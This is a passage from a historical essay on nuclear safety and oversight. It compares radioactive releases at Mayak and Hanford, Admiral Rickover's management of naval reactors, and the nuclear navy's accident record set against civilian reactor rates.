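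Average doses had fallen to 0.05 sievert a year by 1957. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* dates the steep decline from 1951, when Beria was still in charge and the Soviet Union already had its bomb. His rivals arrested him in June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, and had him shot that December, so his removal did not start the decline.

### The Techa River

Mayak dumped much of its early liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that flows past the plant. Between 1949 and 1956, it discharged about 76 million cubic meters of waste containing some 2.7 million curies of radioactivity. About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, under Beria.

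Some 28,000 people lived in villages along the Techa, and many of them drank from it. Cochran and colleagues put the number exposed at 124,000, including people on the larger rivers downstream, and say that nobody had warned them. Metlino, a village of 1,200 people, was seven kilometers from the discharge point. In the summer of 1951, a survey found spots on its riverbank where the dose rate was 5 roentgens an hour, enough to reach the Manhattan Project's daily limit in 72 seconds.

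The survey led Mayak to start sending the waste that September to Lake Karachay, a small lake with no outlet, and to begin damming the upper Techa. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the river between 1953 and 1961, but Standring and colleagues point out that the villagers had already received most of their dose by then. The lake also became a hazard. By 1990 it held 120 million curies, and standing near the discharge pipe for an hour could be fatal. In 1967 a drought exposed part of the lake bed, and wind spread the dust over an area where 41,500 people lived.

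Researchers have found some of the harm. One study of 28,100 people from the riverside villages found 37 cases of leukemia, when between 14 and 23 were expected. Cochran and colleagues found the small increase in other cancers unconvincing. Individual doses are still uncertain. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, reconstructed doses for 48,036 people exposed by the river or by a later accident at Mayak. Their typical estimate for the bone marrow was 0.21 gray (for most of this radiation, a gray is equivalent to a sievert). A person's true dose could easily be a third of the estimate or three times as much.

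### The explosion of 1957

The later accident began in steel tanks that Mayak had used since 1953 for its most radioactive liquid waste. Each tank held 300 cubic meters and sat in a concrete trench full of cooling water, because radioactive decay kept heating the waste. Some monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. As the liquid evaporated, the tanks grew lighter and floated upward, which broke the seals on their pipes and let waste into the cooling water. The plant could not clean that much contaminated water, so the operators switched to cooling the tanks only part of the time.

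Then the cooling failed completely in a tank without working instruments. The waste dried out, leaving a mixture of nitrate and acetate salts that heated to about 350 degrees Celsius. On the afternoon of September 29, 1957, it exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw the meter-thick concrete lid 25 meters.

The explosion ejected about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Roughly nine-tenths fell close to the tank. The remaining 2 million curies drifted northeast and contaminated an area with 217 towns and villages and 270,000 people. The authorities evacuated the three worst-hit villages, home to about 1,050 people, within seven to ten days. They took about eight months to start moving another 6,500 people, who had meanwhile been eating contaminated food. Cochran and colleagues put the total number of evacuees at about 10,700, while Standring and colleagues give 10,200.

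Beria had been dead for almost four years. His organization may have designed the tanks, but his successors chose to keep running them without instruments. They had an understandable local reason for each compromise, and no outside inspector could make them stop and fix the first failure.

Western readers learned of the accident in 1976, when the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in *New Scientist*. When people doubted him, he searched Soviet ecology journals for traces of it. The papers described plants and animals in a large radioactive area without saying how it had become radioactive, and Medvedev worked out roughly where it was. A group at Oak Ridge largely supported him, while scientists from Los Alamos asked in print whether the Urals were really contaminated. Soviet officials released the details in 1989.

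### A commission instead of a general

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's plants on January 1, 1947. The president appointed the commission's five members, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress had access to the commission's secrets. Nobody at the AEC had power comparable to that of Groves or Beria. But the commission held both delivery authority and technical authority, because it had to produce plutonium and also decided how much radioactive material its own plants could release. The joint committee came closest to providing outside oversight, but it usually wanted more weapons.

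In 1954 Congress created a similar conflict in civilian nuclear power by making the AEC responsible for both promoting and licensing it. Congress ended that conflict 20 years later by moving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to the agencies that became the Energy Department, which still judged the plants' safety itself. Congress did not create an outside body to oversee the plants' safety, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, until 1988.

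The AEC started well. It promptly reviewed safety at Hanford, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate the government's secret radiation research. The reviewers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and installed scrubbers to remove iodine from the exhaust. By 1949 its daily iodine releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. A secret organization had reviewed and greatly improved its own safety, although the end of the war had also removed the main reason for haste.

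### The Green Run

In the fall of 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test, the US Air Force hoped to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making by detecting the gases that plutonium plants give off. It wanted to practice at Hanford, but the plant's emissions had become too low. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which now ran Hanford, agreed to raise those emissions for one night.

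The plan was to dissolve "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. Iodine-131 decays quickly, so this fuel contained roughly 600 times as much of it as usual. The operators also left the scrubbers off. In the early hours of December 3, about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack, probably more than on any other day in Hanford's history.

The plan also called for weather that would keep the gas off the ground near the plant. The weather did not meet that requirement, but Jack Healy, of Hanford's own radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead. He later said he remembered no pressure from the Air Force. The plume hung over the area for days. Contamination on vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term, and some animal thyroids contained about 80 times the permitted iodine.

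Healy was both helping to run the experiment and looking after its safety, the same conflict the AEC had on a larger scale. His superior Herbert Parker wrote that month that the risk had been "negligible", but that the safety staff would resist doing it again. Parker was candid about the problem, but in a secret report written after the experiment. Neither man knew that milk was the main way iodine reached people, and Healy later thought that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known.

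The benefit of the Green Run is hard to find. A secret 1952 AEC review of atomic intelligence mentioned it only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

Hanford also hid its routine work. In 1946, under the Army, a Hanford biologist posed as an Agriculture Department specialist while security agents took him around nearby farms, so that he could hold a radiation detector to the throats of cattle when the owners weren't looking. In 1954, under the AEC, Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about public relations and feared that the readings could let someone work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. They gave the public no figures or warning about the fish until many years later.

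### What the dose studies found

ACHRE estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, so it most likely killed nobody. The wartime releases were more than 80 times larger. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle looked for harm from all the iodine Hanford released from 1944 to 1957. They identified and traced 5,199 people who had been exposed as young children, and gave those who took part thorough thyroid examinations. The *HTDS Guide*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that thyroid disease was about as common among people with high estimated doses as among those with low ones.

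That is reassuring, but it does not prove that nobody got sick. The dose estimates depended on how much milk each child had drunk some 50 years earlier and where it came from. Random errors in these estimates can hide a real effect by mixing up people with high and low doses. If the errors vary as much as the true doses do, a straight-line relationship between dose and disease will appear half as steep as it is. The researchers allowed for uncertainty in several ways, still saw no link, and concluded that any added risk was probably too small to detect. Critics objected in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* that the researchers had exaggerated the study's statistical power and had not dealt specifically with fallout from bomb tests.

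### How the records came out

In February 1986 the Energy Department answered requests from activists by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Reporters and local residents found the words "Green Run" in them. Senator John Glenn then asked Congress's investigators to look for similar cases, and in 1993 they reported 12 more secret releases. ACHRE says further government searches raised the number to several hundred.

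Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. After a fire there in 1969, independent chemists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium, which the AEC traced mainly to leaking waste drums. In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to the Energy Department's weapons plants, which gave agencies outside the department a law they could enforce there. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. The plant stopped making bomb cores that year and never resumed. Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

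ACHRE's October 1995 report examined the secret releases along with human experiments such as the wartime plutonium injections. The committee accepted that national security could justify keeping the purpose of a release secret, but argued that officials might still be able to tell people they faced a risk. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the physical harm from the radiation.

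Outsiders' access to Mayak has since narrowed again. American and Russian scientists jointly studied its workers and people living nearby for some 30 years, but *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the US Energy Department ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### One leader and five commissioners

| Release | Years | Curies | People moved because of it | Official disclosure |
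|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, iodine-131 | 1944–1947 | 685,000 | None | 1986 |
| Green Run, iodine-131 | 1949 | 8,000 | None | 1986 |
| Mayak, waste in the Techa | 1949–1956 | 2.7 million | 7,500 | Around 1990 |
| Mayak, tank explosion | 1957 | 20 million, of which 2 million left the site | 10,200–10,700 | 1989 |

A curie measures how fast material decays, so these totals are only a rough guide to harm. Comparisons between sites also depend on which releases are counted. Brown said at the Kennan Institute's *Plutopia* event in 2013 that Hanford and Mayak had each put two to four times as much radioactivity into the environment as Chernobyl. That fits Mayak if one counts the waste in Lake Karachay. But Hanford's wartime releases of iodine-131 were only about 4 percent of Chernobyl's.

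Still, one-man rule can't be the whole explanation. Mayak put most of its waste into the Techa while Beria was in charge, but the tank exploded under his successors, and Hanford carried out the Green Run under a commission. In both countries, the organization that needed the plutonium decided in secret whether making it was safe.

People at Mayak still fared far worse than people at Hanford, and Beria's power to frighten subordinates may be part of the reason, along with poverty, prison labor and the rush to catch up with the United States. The comparison also doesn't prove that secrecy caused the harm, because both programs were secret.

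The Techa villages offer more direct evidence about secrecy. Metlino stopped using river water in August 1951, but the other villages did not get wells until 1953 and 1954. According to Shishkina and colleagues, people along the river took in about 95 percent of their radioactive strontium between 1950 and 1953. If the villagers had known what was in the river, they could have demanded wells sooner, or at least walked farther for water.

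## How Admiral Rickover ran naval nuclear propulsion, 1949 to 1982

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged the safety of its own plutonium plants, and it gave Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, much the same double role. From 1949 he developed ship reactors, set most of their safety rules and chose the officers who ran them. He was responsible for 152 reactors by 1979 and kept the job until 1982.

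*Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) is the most detailed account of Rickover's methods. Francis Duncan, a government historian who worked in Rickover's office with access to his files, concluded that Rickover was a great man. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain, was much harsher in the book's foreword. He called Rickover "a law unto himself", though he thought the Navy owed him a great deal.

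### Two employers

The Navy sent Rickover to Oak Ridge in 1946 with four other officers and three civilians to learn about reactors. Each had a separate assignment, and Rickover did not have the authority to change that. He made friends with the people who could, and soon the whole group was working for him. When the AEC canceled a power reactor at Oak Ridge, he steered its staff toward studying a submarine reactor, "without the Washington authorities realizing it". He told this story in a 1954 speech to naval students, which Yang published in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*.

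The speech is largely a guide to getting past people who can refuse. Rickover compared the Navy Department to a car with six brakes, which cannot start until all six passengers let go. Anyone who wanted an order from the top had to write it himself and carry it through every office. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* describes how Rickover did this for the nuclear submarine. He and his former Oak Ridge colleagues drafted the letter supporting it that Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Navy's top officer, signed. When the AEC resisted, Rickover drafted a threat from his bureau chief to hire contractors without the AEC. Within 48 hours he also had letters of support from the secretaries of the Navy and of defense, and the AEC gave way.

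Rickover then obtained a post in each agency, as chief of the AEC's naval reactors branch and head of nuclear power in the Navy's Bureau of Ships. The same staff worked for both. The AEC paid for nearly everything at first and still provided about 75 percent of the research money in 1954. Rickover mostly used each agency to get around the other, though two employers might have supervised him more closely than one. He told the students that when one agency's rules forbade something, the other's generally allowed it. If the AEC refused a request, he could reply that the Navy considered it a priority, and he could use the AEC the same way against the Navy.

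Rickover could also take work away from people who would not follow his direction. The AEC's Argonne laboratory designed the prototype reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, but would not accept his technical authority. According to the Naval Submarine League, he gradually moved the work to Bettis, a new laboratory that Westinghouse ran under his supervision.

### Backing from Congress

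Rickover's formal position was never very high. In 1980 he reported to an assistant secretary in the Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's role. In the Navy, two layers of command separated him from the chief of naval operations. Unlike a single empowered manager, he did not formally answer to the top of government, but he could act as if he did because Congress protected him.

Rickover's career nearly ended in 1953, when the Navy passed him over for admiral, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate then held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until the secretary of the Navy convened a special board, which promoted him. Congress also forced his promotions to vice admiral in 1958 and full admiral in 1973.

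Rickover's most useful allies sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. In 1963, when he was approaching the legal age limit, the Navy would keep him only if he lost some of his authority. Its officers particularly resented his veto over who could enter the nuclear program. The committee helped arrange a compromise that kept him for two more years, after which the Navy and the AEC would both have to agree to another term. Rickover won every renewal for the next eighteen years, but the renewals still formally limited his power because either agency could have refused.

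Another limit on Rickover's power mattered more for safety. Congress and the Navy decided how many nuclear ships to build, and fleet commanders decided where they went. Rickover held nearly complete technical authority over naval reactors, and he also had delivery authority over their development because he controlled the laboratories, the contracts and much of the money. A new ship could not start its reactor until he was satisfied that the crew knew enough, however badly a fleet commander wanted it at sea. This division helps explain why the Columbia board treated an office famous for one-man rule as a model of separated authority.

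### Choosing and training the crews

Rickover interviewed every officer who entered the program. His deputy manager from 1960 to 1963 described the process in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three of Rickover's staff saw each candidate first and had to write separate assessments before they could compare notes. Rickover usually agreed with a favorable consensus, but sometimes he noticed something the others had missed. All three once approved an officer for his dedication to the Navy, but Rickover discovered that the man spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds.

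The interviews could also catch errors in the Navy's records. The Navy once nominated an aviator with outstanding performance reports to become second in command of the nuclear aircraft carrier Enterprise. The three interviewers found him dull, and the deputy manager learned that he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Rickover complained to the head of Navy personnel, who withdrew the nomination. The deputy then called the commander who had rated the aviator outstanding. He admitted that he had not seen enough of the aviator to judge him and had not wanted to spoil a good record.

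Rickover's own part of the interview was notorious. He shouted at candidates, asked engaged candidates who had proposed, and, according to Williams, sat them in a chair with shortened front legs so that they kept sliding forward. Beach thought he was trying to establish dominance, since he seldom mentioned nuclear engineering. According to Duncan, earlier interviewers had already tested technical knowledge, and Rickover wanted to see how a person handled the unexpected. In 1954 Rickover estimated that he chose officers successfully about 60 percent of the time, but no one seems to have checked whether the candidates he rejected would have done worse than those he accepted.

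New officers spent six months in a classroom and six months at a prototype, a working reactor on land. About 10 percent failed. Those who passed had to qualify again on their own ship's reactor. After two or three years at sea, they went to Washington for written and oral examinations before they could run a ship's engineering department. Officers about to take command of a ship spent three more months at Rickover's headquarters.

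Rickover wanted his headquarters engineers to know as much as the contractors they supervised. Otherwise, he told students in 1954, headquarters would be "at the mercy of the field" and could only provide money and approve other people's decisions. He recruited engineers straight from college, because he thought experienced ones had fixed habits, and sent them to schools whose courses he had helped to design. Many stayed, and when he left, his twenty division heads had worked in the program for an average of twenty years. The Navy, by contrast, moved most officers to a new job every few years, often before the results of their decisions were visible.

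### How a defect reached Rickover

Rickover collected information from so many people that none of them could easily hide a problem from him. In *Doing a Job*, a speech at Columbia University near the end of his career, he said that about forty people reported directly to him. He also required the captains of nuclear ships to send frequent reports describing their problems "in plain English".

Every working day, Rickover received pink carbon copies of the letters his staff had written, including unfinished drafts. Section heads could not remove or change the copies. According to Yang's *Rickover's Lessons*, when officers protested that they could not keep track of every draft themselves, he replied that it was up to them to make sure he didn't know more about their shops than they did.

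By 1980 Rickover had seventeen field offices at laboratories, shipyards and other sites. The staff were not allowed to socialize with the contractors they watched, and Rickover told one representative that even the two groups' dogs should not become friends.

Duncan describes the reporting rules in detail. Suppose an assistant in a shipyard's field office finds a reactor valve that a worker has marked as tested, but there is no record of the test. The assistant writes and signs a report before the head of the office sees it. The head may add a signed comment and may cross out a paragraph he considers minor, but he may not change the wording, and the crossed-out text must stay legible. The report goes to Rickover with the office's weekly letter. If the problem is urgent, someone telephones him at once.

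Rickover underlines the passage, writes a question beside it and passes it to the engineers responsible for valves. Jean Scroggins, a member of his staff, had the job of making sure each of his questions got an answer within a reasonable time. The valve engineers ask whether other ships have the same problem. The officer in charge of that class of submarine works out the effect on the schedule, and a contracts specialist considers who should pay. They recommend a course of action, and Rickover decides. A young engineer drafts the reply, and a pink copy goes to Rickover.

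The instruction then returns to the shipyard. The field representative tells the yard what is wrong but not how to correct it, because telling it how would make him partly responsible for the yard's work. He still has to make sure the yard acts. Months later, a team from headquarters may spend a week at the yard and follow one job from the first work order to the last signature. Rickover arrives on the Friday to question the yard's managers about the team's findings.

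This system made it easier for inspectors to report bad news when their bosses had deadlines. Nobody at the yard could soften the report, and the assistant did not have to persuade a superior to send it. A letter with no problems in it made Rickover suspicious. But every reporting channel led to him, so the system depended on his wanting to hear bad news and having time to understand it. Connections between problems could also be missed. Duncan mentions a series of small problems at one site, each known to somebody, that all arose because the manager was struggling with the work. Neither the people at the site nor the engineers in Washington had noticed.

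### Margins, checklists and prototypes

Rickover wanted reactors to be "sailor proof", able to tolerate the mistakes that even well-trained sailors make. He preferred simple systems with direct operator control to automatic ones, and he put more effort into preventing accidents than into coping with them.

His decision on shielding shows what he gave up for this. Shielding is heavy, and weight matters a lot in a submarine. The Air Force, which was trying to build a nuclear-powered airplane, chose to save weight by letting the crew receive more radiation. Rickover decided that nobody on his ships would receive more radiation than civilian authorities allowed for civilians. In 1957 a chief of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinner shielding to make the ships lighter, but Rickover kept the thicker shielding.

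Rickover also built full-size prototypes of the ships' reactors on land. The Nautilus prototype started up in the Idaho desert in 1953, and the submarine went to sea in January 1955. In between, a board with one member each from Rickover's office, Westinghouse and the shipyard met every two weeks and decided the same day which lessons from Idaho to apply to the ship. The prototypes later became training reactors, so students made their first mistakes on land with an instructor nearby.

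Operators had to follow written procedures word for word. Rickover would not let "should" mean that a step was optional. At Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that he developed for the AEC, his staff required people to sign legibly for each step, and only if they knew firsthand that it was done. When the station's operators started up a new reactor core in August 1977, they raised part of the fuel for seven seconds, waited twenty-three seconds, and repeated this for about four hours. The chain reaction began at 4:38 in the morning, when the fuel was 0.55 inch from the calculated position.

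A utility company ran Shippingport, but one of Rickover's representatives was in the control room at all times. The representative could shut down the reactor and had no other duties. The representatives intervened only twice in 25 years, both times in 1958, first because the operators were cooling the reactor too quickly and then because the instruments needed correction.

### One responsible person

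Rickover said his methods followed from a moral doctrine. In 1961 testimony on reactor safety to the Joint Committee, reprinted in part in *Reindustrializing America* (Yang 2025), he asked for thoroughly competent people who followed the work day and night, and for an individual who accepted complete responsibility. Without such a person, he warned, "you cannot avoid ultimately having accidents". He wrote of responsibility, "You may disclaim it, but you cannot divest yourself of it", in a statement that appears in Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

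Rickover was blunter in a 1979 essay for federal managers, which Yang republished in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. He complained that governments split programs into parts, gave them to committees or added layers of managers. He saw all of these as forms of shared responsibility, and wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". In testimony to Congress that year, he applied this to his own two posts overseeing naval reactors, one at the AEC and one in the Navy. He argued that if different people had held them, each could have blamed the other.

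Rickover's own practice seems to conflict with the essay's objection to shared responsibility. When corrosion fouled some reactor valves, he held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer at the site. But he had told Congress in 1961 that a person who shares responsibility still has all of it. On that view, each of the four had to answer for the whole problem and could not divide the blame as members of a committee can. Rickover, in turn, had to answer for all of them.

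Under the doctrine, a government knows whom to blame after an accident. The doctrine does less to ensure that the responsible person is right beforehand, and Rickover knew this. The same essay calls an independent check on his work "essential" and warns managers against hoping that a favorite project will succeed despite the evidence. He said he had once asked Congress to end a project it had funded largely on his word. But the doctrine doesn't specify who should check the responsible person, or what happens if he rejects their advice.

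### Who checked Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors developed reactors, wrote the standards for them, trained their operators and decided whether the operators were good enough. Unlike a commercial power company, Rickover did not need a license from an independent regulator, partly because the government owned the naval reactors.

Each ship had a yearly examination that was independent of its crew but not of Rickover. By the mid-1960s he had too many ships for his staff to test every crew, so experienced officers from the fleet took over. Four of them would spend a few days aboard a submarine, running drills, crawling under machinery with flashlights and questioning sailors one at a time. They worked outside his office, but he chose every member of the examining boards and received their reports.

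Outside experts also reviewed the designs. In 1947 the AEC created what is now the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of specialists that advised it on reactor safety. Rickover's engineers prepared carefully before presenting each design to the committee, because a bad report could have badly damaged the program. The committee found that the ships could operate without undue risk as long as Naval Reactors stayed in charge of training the operators. This condition was sensible, but it meant that the committee's approval depended partly on trusting the organization it was reviewing.

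Rickover sometimes asked for more review than the law required. Having to answer outsiders in writing imposes discipline, even on a leader who expects to get his way. Shippingport did not need a license for its new core, but he sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a ten-volume safety analysis in 1975. The commission took more than a year to approve it, subject to some technical changes. Pennsylvania's officials then objected that everyone had concentrated on the new core and neglected the rest of an aging plant. Rickover answered at length and did not completely satisfy them, but the federal reviewers supported him, and the state dropped its questions two weeks before the startup.

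Congress controlled the money and could summon Rickover whenever it liked. In 1959 he claimed that his program could move as fast as one in a totalitarian state, while Congress scrutinized it constantly and had the final say. That was far more scrutiny than Beria's committee faced. But the Joint Committee also protected Rickover. Its members were proud of the program, and he kept reminding them how much its success depended on the way he chose and trained people. Other parts of Congress were less supportive. In 1981 congressional auditors recommended closing Shippingport three years earlier than Rickover wanted. A House committee agreed, but a Senate committee did not.

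Outsiders sometimes found ways to check for themselves. In May 1968 a Japanese government boat measured unusual radioactivity near the American submarine Swordfish in the port of Sasebo. The readings were a thousandth of international limits, but they alarmed the public, and Japan suspended visits by nuclear ships until October. Rickover sent three of his own staff to investigate alongside Japanese experts, and they concluded that the submarine had released nothing. Nobody found a convincing explanation for the readings. The public could have believed the investigators' conclusion more easily if the Americans among them had not worked for Rickover.

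Ten years later a leak revealed how differently the program could describe itself to insiders and outsiders. In February 1978 the *Boston Globe* reported that a doctor suspected too many nuclear workers at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard had died of leukemia. Rickover told a House subcommittee about the strict controls that protected them. An antinuclear group then obtained an inspection report that was highly critical of radiation control at the yard. Rickover had signed it two months before the hearing. He explained that Portsmouth met the federal rules but that he expected better. His explanation is plausible, and the report is good evidence that his inspectors were candid. A federal study in 1980 found no excess of leukemia among the exposed workers. Still, the subcommittee learned about the criticism from activists rather than from Rickover.

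### The case against Rickover

Beach wrote that Rickover's tools were "personal dominance, power, invective, and fear". Williams, who admires Rickover, concedes that much of the Navy and the defense industry despised him. Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, notes that a biography by Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen was published despite a threatened lawsuit. Duncan reports Rickover's response that the man described in the biography could never have accomplished what Rickover did, because nobody can command loyalty or hard work.

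Frightened people hide mistakes. Rickover knew this in principle, and the reporting rules made mistakes difficult to hide. He told students in 1954 that a subordinate who always agreed with his boss was useless. Duncan describes an engineer who got so angry at one of Rickover's tirades that he smashed the admiral's in-box on the floor, yet kept his job and Rickover's respect. But the example of such a bold engineer is poor evidence of what others felt able to say, and Duncan had to rely mostly on people who had stayed. Some of those who left were exhausted and bitter.

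Naval officers also complained about Rickover's effect on command. A captain is supposed to be responsible for his whole ship and to answer to the fleet. Rickover was an engineering specialist who had never commanded a submarine and had no formal authority over ships at sea. Yet an officer he rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine. When a ship did badly in its yearly examination, he berated the captain by telephone and made him explain each failing in writing. A captain might reasonably wonder which of his two bosses mattered more, and might learn to look after the reactor before the rest of the ship. One captain wrote that if nuclear propulsion demanded so much, the Navy should find another way to power its ships.

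Rickover replied that captains were not doing enough commanding. He asked a group of them why they did not walk through their ships after midnight, and why his representative had discovered a breach of procedure before the captain did. He told them that leadership essays in *Proceedings*, the naval officers' magazine, did harm because inexperienced young officers wrote them for one another. The examination rules supported his claim that he was not taking over from the captains. Examiners could not give orders or touch equipment, and the captain could stop any drill he thought unsafe. These rules kept the captain responsible for his ship but did less to protect his independence.

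Other critics accused Rickover of blocking better reactors. Nearly all his ships used pressurized water to carry heat away from the fuel, and people in the Navy and the Defense Department wanted smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors. Duncan answers that Naval Reactors considered the main alternatives. It had tried liquid metal in the submarine Seawolf and found the system corrosive and the coolant highly radioactive. Organic coolants broke down into tar under radiation. Gas cooling required impossibly high-quality fuel. These are good reasons, and other navies and most power companies also chose pressurized water.

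That choice isn't entirely independent evidence, though, because Shippingport had shown the power companies that such reactors worked. The office that judged rival designs had itself spent decades on pressurized water. An outside panel might have reached the same conclusion, but a designer with a new idea had nowhere else in the Navy to take it.

In 1985 the secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for having accepted gifts from contractors, mostly General Dynamics, whose shipyard built many of his submarines. Most of the value was in business travel and lodging, and in souvenirs that he gave to other people. The secretary found no evidence that the gifts had lowered Rickover's standards, and Rickover had spent years accusing shipbuilders, including General Dynamics, of inflating their bills. But he had forbidden his own representatives to have dinner with contractors, on the grounds that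 people slowly come to see things as their friends do, and nobody was in a position to hold him to the same rule.

Beach also accused him of getting rid of every possible successor. Rickover doubted that the program would succeed without him constantly driving it. The best reason to think he was wrong was the staff he had trained, many of whom had been doing the work for twenty years.

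## The nuclear navy's safety record and what explains it

By its own count, the US nuclear navy has operated for more than 7,700 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported over 7,600 reactor-years and 97 reactors in operation as of December 2024. The higher figure comes from a sailor's retirement notice, The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, which includes what looks like the program's standard description of itself in August 2025. The notice also lists 273 as the total number of reactors the program has operated.

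The navy's total of reactor-years has grown by about 100 a year since 2003, when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it at 5,500. That is close to the number of reactors in the fleet, so the navy apparently counts all of a reactor's time in service, including months in port. Power companies run their reactors near full power for most of the year, so a naval reactor-year probably involves much less use than a civilian one.

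### What "no reactor accident" covers

The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* makes this claim without defining "reactor accident". The closest thing to a published test is based on doses to people. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) explains that the department must appoint an investigation board if an event gives someone an external dose of 10 rem (0.1 sievert) or more. No event in the naval program has reached that level.

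That is a good result for the workers, but worker doses are a poor test of whether a reactor failed. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, yet the highest whole-body dose to a worker in the following weeks was around 4 rem. The navy would presumably call a melted core a reactor accident whatever the doses were, but outsiders have to trust it to do so.

Smaller events do not undermine the Navy's safety record. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had leaked slightly radioactive water, possibly for two years, while visiting ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The total was less than a millionth of a curie, which could not plausibly have hurt anyone. Naval Reactors records lesser mistakes as "radiological incidents" and has repeatedly widened the definition to include smaller ones. This is a sensible way to keep people alert, but as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge,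 it means that nobody can judge the program's progress by counting incidents.

The dose figures are easier to compare over time, and they show very low exposure. In 2025 the program's total exposure was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the fleet had 17 percent more nuclear ships. The average monitored shipyard worker received 0.009 rem that year, and the average person in the fleet received 0.006. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. In 1967 the program adopted an annual limit of 5 rem, which became the federal limit 27 years later. The average annual dose since 1954 has been about 0.1 rem per person, roughly a thousandth of what Mayak's reactor workers received in 1949.

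The average lifetime radiation dose among everyone the program has monitored is below 1 rem. By the standard estimate, a dose of 1 rem to each of 10,000 workers would cause about 4 cancer deaths, in addition to the roughly 2,000 expected without it. Most studies of the program's workers found no link between dose and cancer deaths, though one found a slight rise in leukemia with dose.

Naval Reactors employees wrote the report, and their director approved it, but outsiders have checked parts of the record. A federal health institute examined the Portsmouth shipyard's dose records in 1983 and judged unreported accidents extremely unlikely. In 1991, after a 14-month review, congressional auditors found that the program's laboratories measured and reported exposures accurately.

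The count of injury claims is less reassuring. The program lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury, of which 73 succeeded, and considers all 73 awards unjustified. In 2020 it found that its list had omitted 73 veterans' claims, including 43 successful ones. Since 2023 it has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs because it thinks the department grants them without scientific grounds. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128. The program may well be right about the science, since 89 percent of the claimants in those cases had lifetime doses below 1 rem, but it now reports the disputed claims in a footnote instead of in its table.

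### What the count can prove

At 7,700 reactor-years, the navy's record rules out accident rates above about 3/7,700, or one in 2,570 reactor-years.

One test of whether the navy is safer than civilian nuclear power is how likely its record would have been at the civilian accident rate. Civilian power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with five undisputed cases of severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. At this rate, the navy would have expected 7,700/4,000, or about 1.9, such accidents in its 7,700 reactor-years, and its chance of having none would have been e^(−1.9), or 15 percent.

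The answer depends heavily on which civilian rate is used. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of one tsunami, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident. Adding partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, brings the number of damaged reactors to about ten.

| Assumed civilian rate | Accidents the navy would expect | Chance of none |
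|---|---|---|
| US regulator's benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000 | 0.8 | 46% |
| Three severe accidents, one in 6,700 | 1.2 | 32% |
| Five severely damaged reactors, one in 4,000 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Ten damaged reactors, including partial meltdowns, one in 2,000 | 3.9 | 2% |

These calculations treat the civilian rate as known, but it is only a rough estimate based on a handful of accidents. Comparing the two groups directly allows for this uncertainty. Civilian reactors account for 20,000 of the 27,700 reactor-years, so if both groups had the same true rate, each accident would have a 72 percent chance of being civilian. The chance that all five would be civilian is 0.72^5, or about 20 percent. With ten accidents, it is 4 percent.

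The record alone does not prove that the navy runs reactors more safely than power companies do. The comparison favors the navy if we include the partial meltdowns, but several of those happened in experimental designs that nobody uses now.

### The Army's reactor and the Soviet submarines

The navy's record contrasts more sharply with those of other military programs. The US Army built eight small reactors, mostly to power remote bases, and ran them for about 60 reactor-years in all. An accident at one, SL-1 in Idaho, killed its whole crew on January 3, 1961.

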